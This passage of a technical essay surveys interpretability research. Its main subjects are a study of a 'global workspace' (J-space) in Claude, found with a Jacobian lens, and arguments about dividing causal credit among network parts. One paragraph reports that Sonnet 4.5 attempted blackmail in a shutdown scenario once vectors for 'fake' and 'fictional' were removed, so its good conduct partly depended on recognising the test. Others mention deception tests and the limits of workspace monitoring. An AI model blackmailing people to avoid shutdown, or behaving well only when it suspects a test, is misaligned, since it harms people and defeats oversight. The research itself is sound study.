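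The tokens on which the models disagree are often ones where the base model is itself uncertain. Some of this overlap is built into the measure, because the disagreement score equals the base model's uncertainty plus a term for how far the two models' predictions differ. But the base model's uncertainty alone predicted which MATH500 answers would be wrong with a score of 0.718, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the reasoning model's predictions raised this only to 0.773. On GSM8K the scores were 0.817 and 0.851. A controller might therefore get much of the information it needs about when to intervene from the base model alone.

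## Claude's workspace: a controller with no boundary

An experimenter who steers a base model can leave out the steering vector and see what the network does without it. In Claude, Anthropic's language model, a set of internal directions seems to do a similar job, but nobody added them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe these directions as a workspace. The directions carry concepts that the model works out partway through its layers without writing them down, and that many later steps use. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), states that the workspace "wasn't designed or programmed by us". The directions run through the same residual stream as everything else, so an engineer can't isolate them as a separate component.

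The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness that describes the brain as many specialised processors working in parallel. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared channel that all the processors can use. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude has something that functions like this channel, but took no position on whether Claude has experiences. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

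### How the Jacobian lens works

The *Jacobian lens* finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either now or later in the text. It takes four steps:

1. Take the residual stream's vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, called $h_{\ell,t}$.
2. Calculate how a small change in each number of this vector would change each number of the final layer's vector, at the same token and at every later one. These slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian.
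3. Average the matrices over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
4. Multiply an activation by the average matrix, then apply the model's usual last step, which converts a final vector into a score for every token.

The average matrix for a layer is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

and the readout is

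$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single average matrix.

The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in a particular text. An activation for France makes "Paris" more likely in a sentence about capitals and "euro" more likely in one about money. Over many texts, these specific effects mostly cancel out, leaving a tendency to mention France.

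Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". In the middle layers, the readout includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth. Below about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, which is the proposed workspace, they tend to name ideas related to the task. After that, they show the next token.

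### From the lens to the J-space

Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction linked to one token, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation at all. To define something narrower, the researchers allow only a few vectors at a time, and none with a negative weight:

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

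The *J-space* is the set of all points that such sums can reach, with $k$ usually no more than 25. It isn't a linear subspace, because the sum of two of its points can require up to 50 vectors and so fall outside it. An algorithm searches for the sum closest to a given activation. That sum is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is the remainder. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

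### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped two of them. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap changes it to 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged. When they made this swap at every token, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

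The researchers tested 50 questions of this kind, each with one unspoken intermediate step. When they swapped the intermediate concept for a random alternative, the answer matching that alternative became the model's first choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", so they also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the concept.

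An arithmetic problem gives even clearer evidence that later layers compute with these values. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, much more likely. The effect of 63 depended on which value it replaced, so it wasn't just pushing the model towards one answer.

These results show that J-lens vectors matter, but other directions that represent the same concepts might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over relevant prompts. They split each vector into its J-space component and its remainder, then swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and named it. In the other, it answered questions that required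 an intermediate step it didn't write out.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in top 5 | Unspoken step: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, the J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. The researchers scaled every disturbance to the same size, so a larger disturbance can't explain the 59%. But this scaling also magnifies the J-space component, which at 6.5% of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore measures the effect per unit of disturbance, not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. This is less of a concern because, in a separate experiment where the researchers injected a concept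 and asked the model to report it, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

The last row of the table treats the J-space as a mediator. On questions with an unspoken step, the remainder's success rate falls from 28% to 6% if the concept can't re-enter the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

How well a swap works depends on the concept. In Anthropic's summary, replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The swap put the right new answer first in 42 of 48 trials for countries, but in none for number words. Across all four categories (countries, number words, months and animals), it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, so countries are the most favourable case. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept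 was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may have been using some other representation of it.

### Asking the model to hold a concept in mind

The researchers also tested whether instructions can change what is in the J-space. They had the model copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in several layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied text contained no trace of either task.

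The concept almost never reached the top of the readout when the prompt didn't mention it. Naming it somewhere in the prompt worked nearly as well as an instruction to think about it, so much of the effect is ordinary priming. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence much more, which is better evidence that instructions can control the J-space.

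This control doesn't seem to extend to activity outside the J-space. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, its J-space activity for "python" rose sharply. A probe for Python code outside the J-space hardly moved, though it did respond to real Python code. The instruction apparently added a label without changing how the model represented the code.

### Suppressing the J-space

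To see what the model does without these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the 10 strongest J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers. They kept any vector for the 10 tokens the model was most likely to write next, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. They varied the ablation's strength by changing the range of layers. About 25 vectors are typically active, so some of the J-space's contents remain, although Anthropic describes this as deleting the J-space entirely.

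The model stayed fluent even under heavy suppression. Its scores barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding answers in a passage. But its scores on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from near-perfect to almost zero, and its performance on summaries, analogies, translation and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

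The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the results fit it only roughly. Performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, also fell below Haiku 4.5's, although recalling a fact seems no more deliberate than choosing one from a list. Perhaps recognising the right answer needs less of the J-space than producing it. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

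Removing the strongest vectors disturbs the activations a lot, and any large disturbance might harm difficult tasks first. For the questions with an unspoken step, the researchers compared suppression with removing random directions. A random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation, so this control is weak unless the two disturbances are equally large.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness while they suppressed the J-space in layers 38 to 54. Three versions of Claude still wrote coherently but used far less language about experience. Control disturbances matched in size at every token and layer had little effect. Suppressing the J-space also had this effect when the model described how another person felt, so the effect isn't specific to claims about itself. In Haiku 4.5, the text became incoherent before its style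 changed.

A swap can separate tasks more precisely than general suppression, because it changes one piece of information that all the tasks need. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Naming the language and continuing the passage both require information about the passage's language, but only naming it depended on that part of the J-space.

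### Many readers and many writers

A shared workspace should connect to many components, so the researchers looked for these connections in the model's weights. They measured how strongly the next feed-forward step amplifies different directions. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced up to about 10 times as much output as random directions, while the output directions of individual neurons produced no more than random ones. The share of neurons whose weights matched a J-lens vector more closely than a neuron direction rose from about 15% before the workspace to 60–65% within it.

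This result follows partly from the method. The lens selects directions by their average effect on the output, and the next feed-forward step is on the path to the output, so one would expect it to respond to them strongly. The output weights of neurons in the *preceding* layer also align with J-lens vectors much more than chance would predict. This evidence about writing is more independent of the method, because $J_\ell$ depends only on the layers after $\ell$. Alignment is strongest early in the workspace for reading and late for writing.

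Some attention heads also specialise in carrying these directions from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of workspace heads that did this best, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers didn't lower it. Switching off the workspace heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the other heads. This is the closest the study comes to removing a physical part of the workspace, but these heads only carry its contents, and other components still write and use those contents.

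### How far this resembles a controller

The J-space does some of what a controller does. It stores intermediate results that determine what later layers compute, and it can also keep a word out of the output. The researchers showed the model a sentence that implied France without naming it, then asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace made the model about five times as likely to answer "France", but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. Removing the vector from the late workspace made "France" less likely in both cases. The same concept therefore helps to block the word in early layers and to produce it in later ones.

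But the J-space doesn't determine its own contents. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of the line length, yet no numbers appear in the J-space. When someone asks for the length, numbers do appear there, and changing them changes the answer. The question must trigger some process that brings the number in, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified it. If a controller is the part that determines which information other parts can use, the J-space is more like a whiteboard that another process writes on than like a controller.

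The J-space also differs from the scratchpad that Javat and Kazakov added to a mixture-of-experts model. Engineers gave that scratchpad its own 128 numbers, so they can disconnect it or train a version of the model without it. Nobody can do either with the J-space. Any language model, even an untrained one, has J-lens vectors, because its activations always have some average effect on its output. The model learns to use these vectors during training, and that use is spread over weights throughout the network.

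Researchers can train the model to put different concepts in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about principles such as honesty. When they then tested it without asking it to reflect, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its J-space, and it behaved more honestly on two tests. To test whether those words caused the improvement, they removed the vectors for ethics-related words from both the original and the retrained model. Lower scores mean less dishonesty or deception.

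| | Hiding fabricated work | Following deceptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Improvement from training | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Improvement from training, vectors removed | 0.03 | 0.25 |

On the first test, removing the vectors eliminates about five sixths of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the new J-space contents were responsible. On the second, about three quarters of the benefit of training remains when the vectors are removed from both models. Removal raises the trained model's score by 0.18, more than half of the 0.33 improvement, but it also raises the original model's score by 0.10, worsening both. Most of the improvement on this test must therefore have come from something else, such as other words or changes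 outside the J-space.

### Why a share for the J-space is hard to define

The J-space has no fixed parts to assign credit to. J-lens vectors overlap, and there are more of them than dimensions, so the same activation can have several descriptions. Suppose the vectors for "orange" and "lemon" are at right angles and the vector for "citrus" lies halfway between them. One unit of "orange" plus one unit of "lemon" is the same activation as 1.41 units of "citrus". Removing the "citrus" direction erases the activation, while removing "orange" leaves the "lemon" part. An investigator who asks whether "orange" or "citrus" caused the output is comparing terms from two descriptions of the same activation.

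Related words make single ablations misleading in practice too. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Removing the vector for one of these words may have little effect because the others remain, even if the idea they share is essential.

The boundary between the J-space and the remainder also depends on $k$. The researchers used 16 vectors to split concepts in the naming experiment and 25 for the questions with an unspoken step, and they removed 10 in the suppression tests. These are reasonable choices, but a larger $k$ moves part of the remainder into the J-space by definition. Any claim about how much the J-space contributes to a behaviour therefore needs to include the value of $k$.

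The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token, so it shows "blackmail" as "black". A variant called the template lens, which averages the model's activity just before it would write a given word, can handle longer ones. Using this variant, the researchers replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early instead of the intermediate step. If the workspace contains concepts without single-token names, the original lens counts them as part of the remainder and underestimates the J-space's role. This could explain some of the failed swaps with number words.

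Averaging can also hide a controller. For example, a signal that reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question might make "yes" more likely in half of all texts and less likely in the other half. Its average effect on "yes" would be zero, even though it determines every answer. The lens would find this signal only if it also made the model more likely to write a word such as "opposite". A method that looks for stable effects on words is well suited to finding the contents of a workspace, but it can miss the signals that control how the model uses them.

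Finally, the definition of the J-space at a given layer depends on the later layers, because $J_\ell$ includes them. Retraining only the layers after layer 60 would change the J-space at layer 40, even though the activations at layer 40 would stay the same for any given text. So the J-space isn't a module, since any description of it has to include the later layers too.

Researchers can still test a claim about specific vectors without completely dividing the network. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 when the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the scenario as artificial, although it still refused in 93% of runs.

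### The commentaries and the later tests

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, have given the finding its closest outside examination. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), calls it "a landmark in consciousness research". Anthropic invited the commentary, and the two discussed the study with one of its researchers while it was in progress. Their questions changed parts of the study.

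One of their doubts concerns *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace, which the first draft hadn't shown for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues later tested inputs that blended the representations of two countries, using 16 pairs. In early layers, the activity changed gradually with the blend, but from about layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. That measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes where the workspace begins. But activity outside the J-space also became sharply divided, only slightly later, so the switch isn't unique to the J-space. The researchers say it is unclear whether this matches ignition in the brain.

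Dehaene and Naccache also considered 25 simultaneous concepts too many for a workspace, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. They suspected that many of the 25 words described the same idea, and new tests supported this. With lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the J-space at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. Tasks competed moderately. When the model did arithmetic while thinking about a concept, the computed answer appeared near the top of the readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it did only arithmetic.

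Claude's workspace still differs from the brain's in two ways. The theory predicts that the workspace has neurons with a special anatomy, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache regard this difference as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, but it matters a great deal for attribution, because an investigator could remove dedicated neurons. Dehaene and Naccache give more weight to the lack of loops. The brain uses loops to sustain its workspace, while a transformer sends information through its layers only once per token. They add that the sequence of layers, and the model's use of the text it has already written, may partly make up for this. Gurnee and colleagues agree about the differences and don't claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, with separate processors competing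 for access. They also don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch every harmful plan, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

That limit also applies to what the model can say about its own decisions. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier research from the same group, in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers bore little relation to how it actually added them. This can happen when the J-space reveals an important intermediate result but not how the model computed it, as seems to be the case for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition apparently takes place outside the J-space, and only its result, 21, appears there. A map of the influences between the steps likewise showed most of the influence on the answer passing through the remainder.

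Independent tests are especially important here because outsiders can't examine Claude's weights. Anthropic has released code that applies the lens to open models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open model. Nanda leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

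## Whether there is one correct division of credit

The J-space has no fixed parts, because its overlapping vectors allow several descriptions of the same activation. But fixed parts wouldn't guarantee a unique division of credit either. The Stroop unit has two distinct inputs, and five methods still divided the credit between them in five different ways. One of those methods may be right and the others approximations of it. Biologists had the same dispute about genes and environment, and one of them concluded that no correct division exists.

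### Bricks, mortar and the height of plants

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the bricks that the other sets, comparing the amounts of the two materials would be an absurd way to work out who built how much of the wall. He considers it just as absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings. When causes interact, he argues, nobody can quantify how much each contributed to a single event.

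Geneticists usually respond by asking how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with genetic differences, rather than how much of one plant's height comes from its genes. An invented example with two equally common genotypes shows why Lewontin rejects this too. Genotype 1 grows to 20 cm in a cool place and 30 cm in a warm one. Genotype 2 grows to 10 cm in the cool place and 40 cm in the warm one.

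| Plants in cool places | Variation due to genotype | Due to temperature | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The plants respond to temperature in the same way in all three rows. Only the places where they grow differ, yet genotype's share of the variation goes from zero to all of it. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total. Both genotypes might grow to 25 cm at a temperature halfway between cool and warm, so if most plants grow near that temperature, moving them all to a warm place makes their heights differ more.

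The scores on ARC-AGI-3 had the same problem because the harness's share depended on which models were compared. A share of variation is also a poor guide to what to fix. Lewontin points out that a simple change of environment can completely alter a trait even when its heritability is 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all the variation. Likewise, if a group of robots share the same policy, differences between their planners could account for all the variation among them, but retraining the policy could still be the best way to improve them.

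Lewontin's alternative is the *norm of reaction*, a table or graph that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The table of the Stroop unit's four outputs is a small norm of reaction. It contains everything the shares summarise, and it doesn't change when some combinations become more common. The shares are safe to use only if the effects are additive, meaning that switching genotypes makes the same difference in every environment. Lewontin warns against inferring additivity from a study that found little interaction, because a study with a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate interaction.

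He limits his argument to dividing credit among interacting causes. It doesn't apply to deciding which of two alternative causes was present. If a robot drops a cup because either its camera cable came loose or its planner chose the wrong cup, an engineer can find out which happened without dividing credit between them.

Later critics mostly dispute the details. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors such as temperature. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, supports the main point by arguing that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of a cause's strength even for whole populations.

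### Gravity, electricity and height

Some causes that act together have well-defined shares. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1988) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Each force is the same whether or not the other is present, and the two add up to the total force. A physicist can therefore answer the question by examining this one particle.

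Sober contrasts this with a person's height. No law gives the height that a set of genes would produce without an environment, so examining one person's genes and surroundings isn't enough to divide the credit between them. Biologists study a population instead, which brings back Lewontin's problem.

A transformer resembles both cases. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so the final vector is an exact sum, and one can compare the layers' contributions as one compares forces. The routing ledger that Javat and Kazakov built divides credit this way. But what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers added, so the contributions are also more like the case of height.

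### What Shapley's axioms settle

Defenders of the Shapley value can answer Lewontin with Shapley's 1953 proof that only one division satisfies four reasonable conditions. Three are the fairness properties that Fakhar and Hilgetag list: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part that never contributes gets nothing. The fourth is additivity, which means that if an outcome is the sum of two others, each part's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

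The proof is easy to follow for a controller and a network. Split the outcome into three amounts:

- one that appears whenever the controller is present;
- one that appears whenever the network is present;
- the interaction term, which appears only when both are.

The controller gets all of the first amount because the network never contributes to it, and the network likewise gets all of the second. Removing either part eliminates the third amount, so the two are interchangeable there and each gets half. By additivity, each part's total credit is the sum of its shares of the three amounts.

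This shows that anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept the Shapley value, but not that anyone should accept the conditions. Shapley was dividing a coalition's earnings, where money has to be paid out and an equal split of a joint gain may be a fair agreement. A neural network's output doesn't have to be distributed to anyone, so this reason for an equal split doesn't carry over.

The condition that interchangeable parts get equal shares splits the interaction in half. Without it, any split of the interaction would satisfy the remaining conditions. The task signal in the Stroop unit could then get anywhere from 56% to 88% of the credit, the range between the results of testing it alone and ablating it.

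The result also depends on what counts as one part. Suppose a system works only if its controller and all 32 layers of its network are present. If the network counts as one part, the controller gets half the credit. If each layer counts separately, all 33 parts are interchangeable and the controller gets 3%. Both calculations describe the same system and satisfy every condition.

The conditions also don't specify what it means for a part to be absent. An evaluator has to choose a baseline and decide whether to remove the part at run time or retrain without it. In the Sudoku experiments by Rodrigues and Kang, wiping HRM's slow latent at run time lowered the score by 19.3 points, but a looped transformer trained without a slow latent scored only 0.4 points below HRM. Either result could stand for "the fast part alone", so the gain from adding the slow part is 19.3 points or 0.4, depending on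 the test.

The Shapley value is therefore one correct division once an investigator has chosen the set of parts, what it means for a part to be absent, and the scale. The investigator has to defend each of those choices separately.

### When parts can be studied apart

A less ambitious question is whether one can study the parts separately at all. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a condition for this and illustrates it with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to even out.

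Suppose each room has two cubicles, and heat passes between them 100 times as easily as between rooms. By the time the temperature difference between the cubicles has fallen below 1% of its starting value, more than 90% of the difference between the rooms remains. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run, a room responds only to the average temperature of its neighbours, so anyone studying it can ignore the individual cubicles next door.

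The two-system robot Helix meets the short-run condition by design, because nothing the planner computes can reach the policy between one latent and the next. An engineer can therefore hold a latent fixed and study how the policy responds to the camera. It is unclear whether Helix meets the long-run condition, because a latent can contain much more than a summary. In OpenHelix, performance hardly changed when the latent stayed fixed for a whole task, which suggests that OpenHelix's policy mostly needs a summary of the instruction.

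An experimenter would measure near-decomposability in a real system by disturbing one part, recording how soon and how strongly the other changes, and checking whether a few summary numbers predict that change. Counting the connections between parts is a poor substitute. Béna and Goodman built modules that specialised only weakly even when just one in nine of the possible connections between them was present.

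Simon's condition concerns a running system, but two parts can be nearly independent while they run and still have shaped each other in training. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang et al., 2021) proposes a criterion for the learning itself. The feedback that changes one decision-making component should share no information with the feedback that changes another, beyond what follows from the components' current state and what happened in the episode. Chang and colleagues check this by drawing the learning algorithm as a causal diagram and looking for hidden links between the updates.

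Suppose a robot has learned to turn left at one junction and right at the next, and a new wall blocks the right turn. Only the second decision needs to change. *Policy-gradient* methods, which make actions more or less likely according to the reward that follows, fail the criterion because, in a typical version, the crash at the second junction also counts against the correct turn at the first. Some methods that estimate the value of each action pass if the robot never returns to an earlier state. They update the first turn using only its immediate reward and the estimated value of reaching the second junction, so the crash doesn't affect that update. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, these methods also needed less experience to adapt when only a few decisions had to change.

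Training a planner and a policy end to end would also fail the criterion, because the same error changes both and the planner's update depends on the policy's weights. To test a real system, an experimenter could replay one training example, alter only the feedback to the network, and see whether the controller's update changes. The parts of a system that passed would be easier to modify separately. They could still be entangled when the system runs, because the effect of one part can depend on the output of the other even if their updates are independent.

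### Tests that give a false picture

An ablation can point to the wrong parts even when the parts are well defined. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes one cause. When the researchers removed an attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter language model, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer and made up for much of the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would encourage such backups.

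Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and found that this *self-repair* was common but incomplete, and that it varied greatly from one prompt to the next. Part of the repair comes from a routine step that rescales the residual stream before the model's output. Removing a head's contribution can shorten the stream's vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. This can restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect without any component acting as a backup.

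An invented example shows how self-repair affects the division of credit. A head adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 7 if the head is missing. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 3 points, ablating the backup doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 10. The Shapley values are 6.5 for the head and 3.5 for the backup, even though the backup did nothing in the run under study.

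*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) is the best-known warning about lesion experiments. Jonas and Kording simulated the 6502, the chip family behind the Atari game console, because engineers understand its design completely. They disabled individual transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Of the 3,510 transistors, removing any one of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered for only one or two games, and a neuroscientist might easily have labelled some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

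The games differ in their programs, which are stored in memory outside the chip. A transistor may matter for one game merely because that game's program uses an operation the others don't. The lesions correctly showed what each game needed in order to start, but labeling a part by game confuses what the game needs with what the part does. The experiment shows that a method can fail to recover a design even with perfect access to every part. It doesn't show that lesions are useless in brains and neural networks, because these don't separate program from processor so neatly.

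A language-model experiment shows how similar mistakes can pass the usual checks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model questions about capitals with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions.

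But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations barely changed between questions, so the neurons apparently supply a constant signal that the model needs, with nothing specific to Paris. Additivity makes the shares well defined, as Lewontin observed, but someone could still misunderstand what they measure.

### One behaviour, different mechanisms

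Two systems can behave alike even though their controllers act in different places. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The obvious mechanism would be a gate that blocks the irrelevant information early, much as the task signal in the Stroop model leaves one pathway unresponsive.

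The recordings didn't fit that explanation. Information about both motion and colour reached the prefrontal cortex in both contexts, but only the relevant kind built up into a decision. A recurrent network trained on the same task behaved similarly. Its context signal changed the network's dynamics and left the inputs largely unchanged, so the same input moved the network towards a choice in one context and died away in the other.

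Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out how these mechanisms can combine. Let the vector $i$ be the immediate change that a piece of evidence makes in the network's activity. Let $s$, the selection vector, describe how much a change in each direction eventually moves the decision. The effect of the evidence is then $s \cdot i$, and the difference between two contexts is

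$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i + \Delta s\cdot\bar{i}$$

where a bar marks the average over the two contexts. In the first term, context changes the input, and in the second, it changes the dynamics. Suppose a piece of evidence counts fully in one context and not at all in the other. A network can achieve this by keeping $s$ fixed and turning $i$ to a right angle with it, or by keeping $i$ fixed and turning $s$. The choices would be the same, but all of the credit moves from one term to the other.

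Averaging makes the two terms add up exactly and gives the same result as the Shapley value, with half the interaction in each term. In the two pure cases, only one factor changes, so there is no interaction and every method of division gives the same result.

Pagan and colleagues built recurrent networks that used various mixtures of the mechanisms. They also trained rats to judge a series of sounds by either location or pitch, and found that individual rats appeared to use different mixtures. All the rats had learned the same task, so their average performance couldn't reveal the mechanism. More detailed measurements could, because context affects the decision at once when it changes the input directly, but takes time when it works through the dynamics.

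Trained networks vary in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can produce qualitatively different algorithms for adding numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. So a conclusion about where one robot makes its decisions may not hold for another robot with the same design and test scores.

### One network, many explanations

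Each rat uses a particular mechanism, even if it is hard to discover which. A more troubling possibility is that a single network fits several incompatible explanations equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

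They first looked for *circuits*, sub-networks that still give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and", that fitted its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from candidate algorithms instead, testing two ways of computing XOR. They found 159 places in the network that perfectly matched one of the two algorithms, and both algorithms had matches.

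The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network grew from two to five neurons per layer, when the search started from circuits. The number fell when the network had to learn several logical functions at once, though only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out competing explanations. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly is also only *sufficient* for it, and the intact network may do something else. Nobody disputes the network's weights or what each neuron computes, but these can be summarised in more than one way. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters more to someone who wants to say that a network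 has a planner and where it is.

Yavuz found a similar problem in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question has the answer "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, and requires a model to identify the main character, Simba, as an intermediate step. Patching 12 neurons with their activity from a question about the main character made the models rank "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons for this and other two-step questions.

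In one model, four neurons were enough to change the Lion King answer. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two combinations with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were more common when confidence in the answer was low, but Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. Patching in activity from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption. Still, when separate groups can each change the answer, calling any one of them "the" cause would be arbitrary.

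Explanations can also fail to transfer between versions of a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant reproduced the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. This suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs, which is easier to accept than several explanations of the same run. An investigator can address it by stating which inputs an explanation covers.

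### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

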